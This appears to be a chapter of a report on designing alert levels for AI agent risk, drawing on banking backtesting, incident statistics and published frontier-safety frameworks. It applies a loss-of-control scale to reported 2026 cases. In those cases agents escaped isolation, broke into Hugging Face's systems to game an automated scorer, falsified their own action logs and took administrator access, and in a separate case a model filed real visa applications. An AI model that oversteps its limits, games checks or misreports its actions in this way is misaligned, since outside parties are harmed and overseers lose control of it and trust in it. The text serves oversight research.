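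Their weakness is that a single answer can decide the level. Minor events don't affect the level under these questions, whether there are 40 or 4,000, although an increase that large could mean that agents had become much harder to control. Adding a question about the rate of minor events, adjusted for exposure, would fix that. The questions also depend on the line between moderate and severe, which is more troubling because MIT's two reviewers reached only fair agreement on severity. If two graders disagree about whether an event is severe, the scheme should treat that as unresolved too, and publish the counts in each severity grade so that readers can see the information the colour omits.

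## Setting the boundaries between levels

Every rule for combining incidents needs boundaries between the colours. Designers can easily choose numbers just because they are round, as in the weighted sum above, which turned amber at 100 points and red at 200. A threshold that may halt a developer's tests needs a better justification. The threshold can be based on how much the count varies by chance, how much risk people have agreed to accept, or a description in words of what should cause alarm.

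| Basis | How it works | What it assumes | Example of an amber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | The level rises at a count that would be rare in normal times | Assessors know the normal rate, and exposure, detection and disclosure stay the same | Eight incidents in a quarter, when four are usual |
| Risk tolerance | The level rises as the estimated risk approaches an agreed maximum | Somebody with authority has set the maximum, and a sound model links the measurements to harm | Monitors block fewer than 99.5% of escape attempts |
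| Verbal description | The level rises when an event fits the description | Different assessors understand the words in the same way | An agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems |

### How bank supervisors use three colours

Banking has long used a threshold based on chance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes a test of the computer models banks use to estimate their possible trading losses in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

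1. Each day the bank's model produces a figure, called value at risk, that the day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time.
2. The bank compares this figure with its actual result. If the loss was larger, the day counts as an exception.
3. Every quarter the bank adds up its exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.
4. The total gives a colour, which affects how much capital the bank must hold against losses.

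The capital requirement is a multiple of the bank's own risk estimate. In the 1996 rules the multiplier started at 3 and rose with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance of this result if the model is accurate | Increase in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 6.7% | 0.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 2.7% | 0.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.0% | 0.65 |
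| 8 | Yellow | 0.3% | 0.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 1.00 |

An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone about 10.8% of the time by chance. Inaccurate models also often stay in it. According to the tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions stays green 43.9% of the time, and one with three times the intended rate stays green 12.8% of the time.

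The committee rejected a single pass mark because any number would either fail too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. If banks failed at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate models would fail, but 37.5% of models with three times the acceptable number of exceptions would pass. The yellow zone covers results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could plausibly produce. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in that zone is presumed to need more capital unless it proves otherwise. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

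The committee also chose the sizes of the penalties to correct for the model's underestimate of losses. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's figure on 2% of days instead of 1%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank would need a figure about 1.14 times as large to get back to 1%, which would raise a multiplier of 3 by about 0.4. The committee made some allowance for extreme losses being more common than a normal distribution predicts. In the current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the middle zone is called amber and the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2, so the red zone still adds a third to the requirement.

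### Why the test works for banks

The expected rate is known because the model's figure is defined as one that losses should exceed 1% of the time. Exposure hardly changes, since every year has about 250 trading days. Reporting is close to complete, because a bank has to work out its profit or loss every day anyway. Under the current rules, a day for which the bank can't produce the figures counts as an exception, so losing data never improves the bank's colour.

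None of these conditions holds for AI incidents. Nobody has established a normal rate of incidents, and the amount of agent activity changes from quarter to quarter. The published count also depends on detection and disclosure, so a quarter in which a developer reports nothing looks like a good one.

The Basel test also relies on each day's result being independent of the others. But an abrupt change in markets can cause a bank to record ten exceptions, and the Basel Committee allows supervisors, very rarely, to treat these differently from ten separate failures. The same reasoning supports counting underlying faults in AI instead of individual events.

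Even with good data, the colour shows only whether the bank's model predicts losses accurately, so a bank can take enormous risks and stay green if its model predicts the resulting losses. The closest AI equivalent would be a test of a developer's own claims. If a developer claimed that its agent tries to escape in no more than 1% of runs of a fixed test, an outside evaluator could run the test 250 times each quarter and use Basel's boundaries unchanged, with amber starting at five escape attempts and red at ten. This would work only if the runs were independent and the agent behaved the same way in the test as outside it.

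### Amber at eight, red at twelve

For published incidents, a designer has to estimate the normal rate. Suppose that years of stable reporting have shown an average of four incidents a quarter. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = e^(−4) × 4^*k* / *k*!

Adding up the probabilities of eight or more incidents gives the false-alarm rate for an amber threshold of eight. Replacing 4 with 8 in the formula and repeating the sum gives the chance of catching a rate that has doubled.

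| Threshold | False alarm in a given quarter | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a doubled rate in a given quarter | Average wait to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 62% | 81% | 1.2 quarters |
| 8 | 5.1% | 19% | 55% | 1.8 quarters |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3% | 28% | 3.5 quarters |
| 12 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 11% | 8.9 quarters |

Amber at eight gives a false alarm about once every five years and misses a doubled rate in almost half of quarters. Red at twelve almost never gives a false alarm, but would take more than two years, on average, to detect that agents had become twice as likely to break their limits. It is better at detecting larger increases, and would catch a tripled rate in 54% of quarters. These levels are reasonable if amber leads to an investigation and red to an expensive response.

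Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Counting more events reduces both. With a baseline of 16 incidents a quarter, a threshold of 24 gives a false alarm 3.7% of the time and detects a doubled rate 94% of the time. This is a good reason to base statistical thresholds on broken limits, which are common, and to use another method for rare disasters.

The calculation is reliable only if the baseline is accurate. If assessors have just one year of data, with 16 incidents in total, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.5 a quarter. If it is six, setting amber at eight gives a false alarm in 26% of quarters. The rate is the same if the baseline of four is correct but developers start noticing 50% more incidents, in which case amber would mostly reflect better monitoring.

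A well-measured baseline also makes a rise more informative. A jump from six incidents to twelve has about a 12% chance of happening by luck when assessors have only the previous quarter to judge what is normal. If they already know that six is normal, the chance of twelve or more is 2%.

Clustering affects the red threshold most. Suppose incidents come in groups, so that the variance of the count is twice its average. Under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model of such clustering, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of eight rises from 5% to 11%. At twelve it rises from 0.09% to 1.8%, about twenty times as high. Abraham and colleagues found much stronger clustering than this in their incident data, so a red threshold that seems very safe may produce false alarms far more often than its designer calculated.

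If developers run twice as many agents, the expected count rises from four to eight, and a designer could raise the amber threshold to 14 to keep false alarms rare. The level would then stay green while outsiders faced twice as many incidents. A scheme meant to warn outsiders should therefore have one threshold for the incident rate and another for the total number of incidents.

### Catching small rises that last

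A threshold for single quarters ignores what happened before. Counts of 6, 7, 6 and 7 never reach eight, but four such quarters in a row are suspicious when the average is supposed to be four. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have long used to spot machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up the excess:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this quarter's count − 5)

The 5 lies between the normal rate of four and the rate of six that this chart is meant to detect. With the four counts above, the running total goes 1, 3, 4, 6, so an alarm set at 5 sounds in the fourth quarter.

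With a true rate of four incidents a quarter, this chart gives a false alarm about once every ten years. If the rate rises to six and stays there, the chart takes about five quarters on average to signal the change. A single-quarter threshold of nine has a similar false-alarm rate, about once every twelve years, but takes six and a half quarters on average to signal the same rise.

The improvement is modest, and it has a drawback for AI. A cumulative sum is especially good at detecting small, permanent changes, and a developer that installs a better monitor causes such a change in its incident count. Assessors should reset the total and estimate a new baseline whenever a developer changes how it searches for incidents, because otherwise the better monitor will eventually trigger the alarm.

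### Starting from the risk people accept

Statistical thresholds show whether things have become worse than usual, but the usual rate may already be too high. A threshold can instead be based on a risk tolerance, which is the most risk that people are willing to accept. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

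Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose bringing this approach to AI. They would preferably state the tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Developers then translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurement:

- A **key risk indicator** tracks the danger, for example a model's score on a test of hacking skills.
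- A **key control indicator** tracks how well the safeguards work, for example how often attempts to get past them succeed.

Each danger threshold comes with a minimum standard for safeguards. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must have a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet the standard, it stops development until it can.

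A simple calculation shows how the pieces depend on each other. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 tests a year with internet access, and agents try to escape in 0.5% of them. That makes 100 attempts. Suppose also that one successful escape in 100 causes severe harm, and that the tolerance is a 1% chance of severe harm per year. For small probabilities,

yearly risk ≈ runs × attempt rate × share not blocked × chance of severe harm

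With these figures, the developer can tolerate one successful escape a year, so it has to block 99% of attempts. To leave a safety margin, a designer could turn the indicator amber when the block rate falls to 99.5% and red when it falls to 99%. If a new model tries to escape twice as often, those boundaries move to 99.75% and 99.5%, and a developer whose monitors block 99.6% of attempts goes from green to amber before any agent has escaped.

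The standard depends on the chance that an escape causes severe harm, which is largely a guess. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in 100, the developer must block 99.9% of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the monitors block at least 99.5%, staff would have to plant about 600 attempts and the monitors would have to stop all of them, by the rule of three. Campos and colleagues accept that linking capabilities to risks in numbers is still difficult, and they suggest expert surveys to fill some of the gaps.

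Somebody also has to choose the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do this through a democratic process. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that two thresholds could separate risks that are unacceptable under any circumstances from those that are acceptable with specific safety measures.

### Few developers give numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds in 12 developers' published safety policies. They scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, where 10% means the policy barely acknowledges the subject.

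| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | No developer had one |
| Numerical thresholds for risk indicators | Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | Nobody scored above 10% |
| Tracking of outside changes, such as more capable attackers | Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less |

Individual policies show the gaps. xAI specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse, but the paper reports no accepted probability to go with it. OpenAI had one of the few numerical risk thresholds, which applied if AI enabled a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

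These scores cover only what companies had written down, so a developer with good internal thresholds could still score badly. The assessment also used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Both papers come from SaferAI, a research organisation that based the scoring criteria on its own proposed framework, so a developer that manages risk in some other way would lose points. Still, the lack of numbers makes a public indicator harder to build, because outsiders can't use thresholds that developers haven't published.

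Some outside pressure to fill the gap comes from the EU's Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the code calls on companies that sign it to set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how these thresholds guide their decisions.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, have based a three-colour scheme on unacceptable outcomes. A red line marks such an outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had earlier proposed that models below the yellow line should need only basic testing and that those above it should face stricter safety requirements.

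The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

| Zone | General meaning | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it | The developer can release the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if people modify them |
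| Yellow | The model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | The developer limits access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The developer suspends development, deployment or both | The developer suspends or postpones the release |

To place a model in a zone, assessors consider where people will use it, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities make the harm possible. Tse and colleagues add another factor, how well society could withstand the damage. A model could therefore move from the red zone to the yellow zone in two years if hospitals and power companies improve their defences. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This approach is flexible, but outsiders can't recalculate the colour.

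Tse and colleagues would set the boundaries lower for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safety training with a few examples. Assessors therefore have to grade the most dangerous version somebody could make rather than the one the developer releases. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. The company gave vetted security partners access first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

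Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published in July 2025, is the last edition to give colours in its summary. It placed all the recent frontier models it tested in the green or yellow zone, and none had crossed a red line. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were yellow. The summary of the next edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes harder tests in five areas and gives no zone colours.

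Results from July 2025 can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China announced that the risk indices on Concordia AI's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline doesn't identify the threshold, so it is not evidence that a model has entered the red zone.

These zones grade one model at a time, as OpenAI's capability tiers do, so they can't replace a status level for the whole field.

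### Thresholds in words

Some events are too rare for a baseline and too poorly understood for a risk calculation. A scheme can still define thresholds for them in words, as the Institute for Security and Technology does for its scale from 0 to 5. A single event can then change the level on the day it becomes known.

A boundary defined in words works only if people agree on what the words mean. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Google DeepMind's policy referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Two honest assessors could disagree for months about whether such a threshold has been crossed, and they would most likely do so when the answer matters most.

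The meaning of some verbal thresholds can also change while their wording stays the same. Stelling and colleagues note that the OpenAI and Anthropic policies they assessed allowed the companies to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. If all developers relaxed their standards together, none would cross such a threshold. A public scale has the same problem if amber means "unusually many" incidents and the assessors' idea of what is usual changes.

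Replacing adjectives with facts that somebody can check helps a great deal.

| Vague wording | Wording that people can check |
|---|---|
| Agents seriously threaten outside systems | An agent used access that the system's owner had not granted, and the owner or the original logs confirm it |
| Agents resist human control | An agent kept working after it received an instruction to stop and was able to stop |
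| Monitoring is inadequate | Monitors cover less than 95% of the hours in which agents have internet access |

Precise wording can miss an event that nobody foresaw, such as agents causing harm in a new way without entering any system. A scheme can therefore let assessors raise the level for an event they consider as serious as those it describes, as long as they publish their reasons. They should then add the event to the written description, so that the next one like it doesn't depend on their discretion.

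A mixture of methods is probably best for AI agents. Statistical thresholds suit frequent minor incidents, tolerances suit safeguards that developers can test repeatedly, and written descriptions suit rare events where a single occurrence should change the level.

### Why incident thresholds react late

An incident threshold can't be crossed until an agent has done something wrong, someone has noticed, and the developer has reported it. If the true rate doubles, detecting the change with an amber threshold of eight incidents takes five and a half months on average. If reports appear three months after the quarter ends, outsiders learn of the increase more than eight months after it began. Developers can replace a model several times in that period.

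If the red level requires a catastrophe, the scale can't give useful warning of one, because even a fast count of incidents comes too late for the worst harms. Aviation and other industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues give reasons why this may not work for advanced AI: some harms could be irreversible, abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do.

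Leading indicators can change before any incident occurs. Capability tests are the most familiar. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had progressed from apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. Concordia AI combines test results into a risk index. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, over a year the highest recorded index rose 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low even as their abilities grew. Some of their successors broke into outside systems in 2026, so a low index is not enough to keep a status level green.

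Tests of behaviour can give a more direct warning. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Customers never used it, so a count of incidents in ordinary use would have missed the change. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the risk indicator got worse but the control worked.

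Monitoring gaps are also worth tracking because they affect how much anyone can learn from the count. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. A public scheme would need a percentage instead of "most". The thresholds below are invented to show the kind of number a scheme could require.

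| Leading indicator | Possible amber threshold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new model completes a type of cyberattack that no earlier model could | A more capable model may also follow its limits better |
| Behaviour in a fixed test | The new model tries to escape twice as often as the previous one | The model may recognise the test |
| Monitoring coverage | Monitors cover less than 95% of agent-hours with internet access | A monitor can watch an incident and fail to flag it |
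| Monitor accuracy | Monitors catch fewer than 90% of the violations that staff plant | Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones |

Assessors should read the incident count alongside measures such as monitoring coverage. If incidents stay at four while monitoring coverage falls from 100% to 50%, the level should probably go up. Campos and colleagues also recommend watching for changes outside the company, such as criminals using AI more.

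A leading indicator should be able to raise the level to amber on its own, or to red for irreversible harms.

### Bringing the level back down

A level that falls as soon as the count drops below the threshold will often change when the true rate has not. Suppose the true rate has doubled from four incidents a quarter to eight and stays there. The count will still be seven or fewer in 45% of quarters, so a level that turned amber would return to green after about two quarters, on average.

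The usual remedy is to make a level harder to leave than to enter. A scheme could enter amber at eight incidents in a quarter and leave it only after two consecutive quarters with five or fewer. If the underlying rate is still eight a quarter, the level would wrongly return to green about once in eight years. It would take about three quarters to return to green if the rate has gone back to four. Requiring three such quarters would make a wrong return rarer, but a correct return would then take about five quarters, and people may stop paying attention to an amber level that lasts that long.

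Banking rules have a similar delay. The Basel Committee uses a separate test to check whether a trading desk's risk model tracks the daily profits and losses the desk would have made if it had kept the previous day's closing positions. A desk that falls into amber on this test can return to green only if it gets a green result and has met the limit on exceptions over the previous 12 months.

For AI, a low incident count shouldn't be enough to lower the level, because a developer can produce one by searching less. Before lowering the level, assessors should check that monitoring coverage is at least as high as when the level rose, that developers are still publishing on the same terms, and that the leading indicators are back below their thresholds. If any of this information is missing, the level should stay where it is.

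A level that rose because of one grave event needs a different condition for coming down. A quiet quarter after a break-in is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, since such events are rare anyway. The level should fall when somebody outside the developer has tested the repair and found that it works. Some risks can't meet this condition, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues conclude that if such a model turns out to be in the red zone after its release, the response has to come from everyone else who hosts it, uses it or defends against it. The level could then fall only when those defences had improved.

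Designers should also watch for a level that falls because the baseline has risen. If the scheme defines "normal" as the average of the past four quarters, a doubled incident rate becomes normal within a year, and eight incidents that once meant amber now mean green. Assessors should therefore keep the baseline fixed until they publish a good reason for changing it, other than that agents now break their limits more often.

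## Testing a published colour scale on the incidents of 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology published its scale for AI loss of control in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach. The institute couldn't have fitted the criteria to the year's best-known incidents, so those incidents are a fair test of the wording.

The paper defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. The scale follows the form of existing warning systems, including the UK's terrorism threat levels, DEFCON, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases and the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The paper describes the scale as conceptual and takes no position on the current level.

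### Seven indicators and six levels

Assessors look for seven kinds of behaviour.

| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to behave well, including planning to evade oversight |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or situations, including coordinating with other AI systems in a way that gets round human control |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in humans, through false statements or by leaving out key information |
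| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors or expanding abilities without permission |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining outside resources beyond set limits, such as restricted services, higher permissions or human help |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training but fails or causes harm in new situations |
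| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment with its developers' intentions over repeated rounds of deployment |

The level depends on where, how often and in what combination these behaviours appear. The next table paraphrases the criteria but keeps the original semicolons and "and/or" in the orange and red rows, because the result depends on them.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, white (baseline) | AI systems operate normally, and nobody has observed any of the behaviours in research, testing or production |
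| 1, green (low) | The behaviours appear only in research environments or controlled evaluations; and/or they appear in adversarial tests or academic studies but not in production or real-world use |
| 2, yellow (medium) | Multiple research findings converge on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents occur; and/or the behaviours appear in deployment but remain sporadic |
| 3, orange (high) | Multiple production incidents show consistent patterns across different deployments or uses; two or more indicators occur together in the same system or context; and/or behaviours that used to be sporadic become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
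| 4, red (severe) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems show that they can operate autonomously outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, black (emergency) | Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures are ineffective and harm occurs at scale; and/or an AI system has operated autonomously in pursuit of misaligned goals, with cascading effects across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

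The paper names no current level, but its evidence rules out white and green. It reports that all seven indicators had already appeared both in experiments and in production, meaning systems that people use. An assessor in February should therefore have started at yellow or higher.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was relying on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, on its own assigned problem, but the agents broke all three limits.

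| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, security staff rebuild the internal service that the agents had misused. Agents regain internet access on 8 July |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents find exposed login details, enter Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
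| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which also gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many could not solve their tasks by the permitted method but still wanted a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

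The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that this data included source code and that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its own customers' data.

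The agents also falsified some records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%. All the examples were small, easily spotted trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Whenever agents gave a reason for altering their records, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not a human.

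Other agents refused to take part, and some of the agents attacking Hugging Face acknowledged in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Twenty visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed a much milder case. It had asked an unreleased research model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, either the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form.

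The form was a visa application on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports one application and then 19 more. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached.

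Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the cases as significantly less severe than the company's cybersecurity incidents. The White House used stronger language for the same cases, calling them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Ghaffary. It also said the activity had stopped. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

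### Counting the indicators

The number of indicators an incident shows affects whether it is orange or red, so an assessor has to decide which of the seven were present in each one.

| Indicator | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Probably. Agents planned to make cheating look legitimate | No sign of it |
| Manipulation | Yes. Agents coordinated in a way that got round human control | No |
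| Deception | Not strictly. The definition requires false beliefs in humans, and the agents' target was a scoring program | Doubtful. Officials received applications that presumably had no real applicant, but processed none |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Partly. Agents expanded their access without permission, but some sacrificed their own runs to help others | No |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Yes. Agents obtained login details, administrator rights and internet access | Arguable. The model used a live government service in place of the practice copy |
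| Goal misgeneralisation | Probably. OpenAI thinks that training may have reinforced the cheating | Probably. The model completed the form but left the practice environment to do so |
| Model and behaviour drift | No. The definition concerns repeated deployment | No |

A strict assessor would find two indicators in the Hugging Face incident, enough for orange, while a generous one would find five, enough for red. The visa case could have from none to three. At three, it would meet one of the criteria for red even though its only known effect was 20 unprocessed forms, because the scale uses the number of indicators and not their severity.

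Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic classed most of the behaviour in its disclosure as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Persistence is arguably the best description of both incidents, but none of the seven indicators covers it.

### Grading both incidents against the criteria

| Level | Criterion | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
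| White | No indications anywhere | Not met | Not met |
| Green | Only in research or controlled evaluations | Unclear. An evaluation reached a real company | Unclear. An evaluation reached a real government site |
| Green | In adversarial tests or studies, but not in production or real-world use | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Yellow | Research findings converge on one indicator, or isolated production incidents | Met, together with similar cases | Met, together with similar cases |
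| Yellow | Sporadic behaviour in deployment | Only if the test counts as deployment | Only if the test counts as deployment |
| Orange | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns | Only if tests count as production | Only if tests count as production |
| Orange | Two or more indicators together | Met | Arguable |
| Orange | Growing frequency, sophistication or coordination | Met | Weak. The rise from one form to 19 may reflect more test runs |
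| Red | Widespread production incidents | Not met | Not met |
| Red | Three or more indicators in one case | Probably met | Met only on a generous count |
| Red | Strategic concealment | Met if fooling an automated scorer counts | No evidence |
| Red | Measurable harm | Met. Hugging Face lost control of private data | Not met |
| Red | Autonomous operation outside limits that undermines safety mechanisms | Met | Partly. The model left its practice environment but disabled no safeguard |
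| Black | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale | Not met. OpenAI eventually stopped the agents | Not met |
| Black | Misaligned autonomous operation with cascading effects | Arguably met | Not met |

The visa case fits yellow reasonably well. The Hugging Face incident could be rated anything from green to black, and assessors who agree on the facts could defend most of those colours.

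### Tests that reach real systems

The lower half of the scale contrasts research with production. Someone who classifies incidents by where they started could call the Hugging Face attack green, since it came from an evaluation of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. That would be absurd for an attack on a real company, but calling the test "production" would also be inaccurate, because no customer was using the agents.

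The evaluation arguably stopped being "controlled" when the agents escaped, which would rule out green. It would still be unclear whether the escape counts towards the production incidents that orange requires.

Much of the year's evidence comes from tests. OpenAI found all six of the cases it reported in September during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Anthropic's break-ins and the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded also happened in tests. The field probably met the criterion for multiple production incidents by August if every test with an outside effect counts as production, but if tests never count, developers could report dozens of such escapes without meeting it.

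Employees' use of unreleased or restricted models is another grey area. In one of Anthropic's cases, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. The researcher was doing real work, not running a test, but the model was not serving a customer.

### One concealed act

The red level has five criteria. Semicolons separate the first four, and "and/or" comes before the last. If "and/or" applies to the whole list, meeting any one criterion is enough, so a single concealed act turns the level red. If it applies only to the last criterion, the level is red when all of the first four are met or when the fifth is.

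The rest of the scale doesn't settle this. The first part of the black level has "and" before its last condition, so all three conditions clearly have to hold. Red's first four conditions have no such word between them. But the summary at the front of the paper lists only those four under red, with no "and/or", which suggests that all four have to hold.

Under the looser reading, the level was already red on the day the scale came out, so none of the events of 2026 could have raised it to red. The criterion on concealment isn't limited to production, and the paper's own evidence in February included experiments in which models concealed their actions and fabricated data to deceive an operator.

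The Hugging Face incident is still red under the stricter reading, because it is enough by itself to meet the fifth criterion, which doesn't mention production. The agents worked outside their limits for days and broke through the isolation meant to contain them.

The definition of black also contains an "and/or". An assessor could argue that the incident meets it because the agents pursued a misaligned goal, cheating on a test, with effects that spread from OpenAI's systems to Hugging Face's and to accounts on four other platforms. The text sets no minimum size for "cascading effects", so it doesn't exclude this reading, though an emergency level was almost certainly not meant to cover an attack that OpenAI ended and that left Hugging Face operating.

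### How many is "multiple"?

The scale separates yellow, orange and red with the words "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread", but gives no number for any of them. It doesn't define an incident either, so the visa case could count as one incident (the faulty evaluation), two (the periods of activity) or 20 (the applications).

"Widespread" could refer to the share of runs, the number of developers or the number of victims. Anthropic found four serious cases among 481 million transcripts, a minute share. But within a few months, agents from two of the world's leading developers broke into other organisations' systems, which an assessor might call widespread. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's four cases all involved the same outside partner, so counting underlying faults would show a much less general pattern.

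The criteria also have no time limit. An incident from 2026 would still count towards "multiple production incidents" in 2030, however well agents had behaved since. White is permanently ruled out, because it requires that nobody has observed any indication. Unless the criteria count only evidence from a set period, such as the past 12 months, assessors have no rule for lowering any level.

### The missing test for reversibility

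The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains the step from orange to red in a way that would settle many of these disputes. Ritika Verma, a co-author of the scale, says there that the step depends on whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. At orange, people can still intervene and correct the system's course, but at red they may start to lose that ability.

A note printed with the scale similarly distinguishes situations where timely intervention can still work from those where "systems cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". But none of the criteria for orange or red covers whether anyone can stop the system. If an agent concealed an action and caused measurable harm, and its operator switched it off a minute later, the case would be red under the listed criteria but orange under Verma's explanation.

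Reversibility is also hard to judge in the Hugging Face incident. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked the model away, apparently without having to destroy anything important. This suggests an orange rating. But its repair in early July had not kept the agents off the internet for even a day. The staff in charge of it didn't know the significance of the message board, so they were trying to fix a damaged service, not stop a group of agents.

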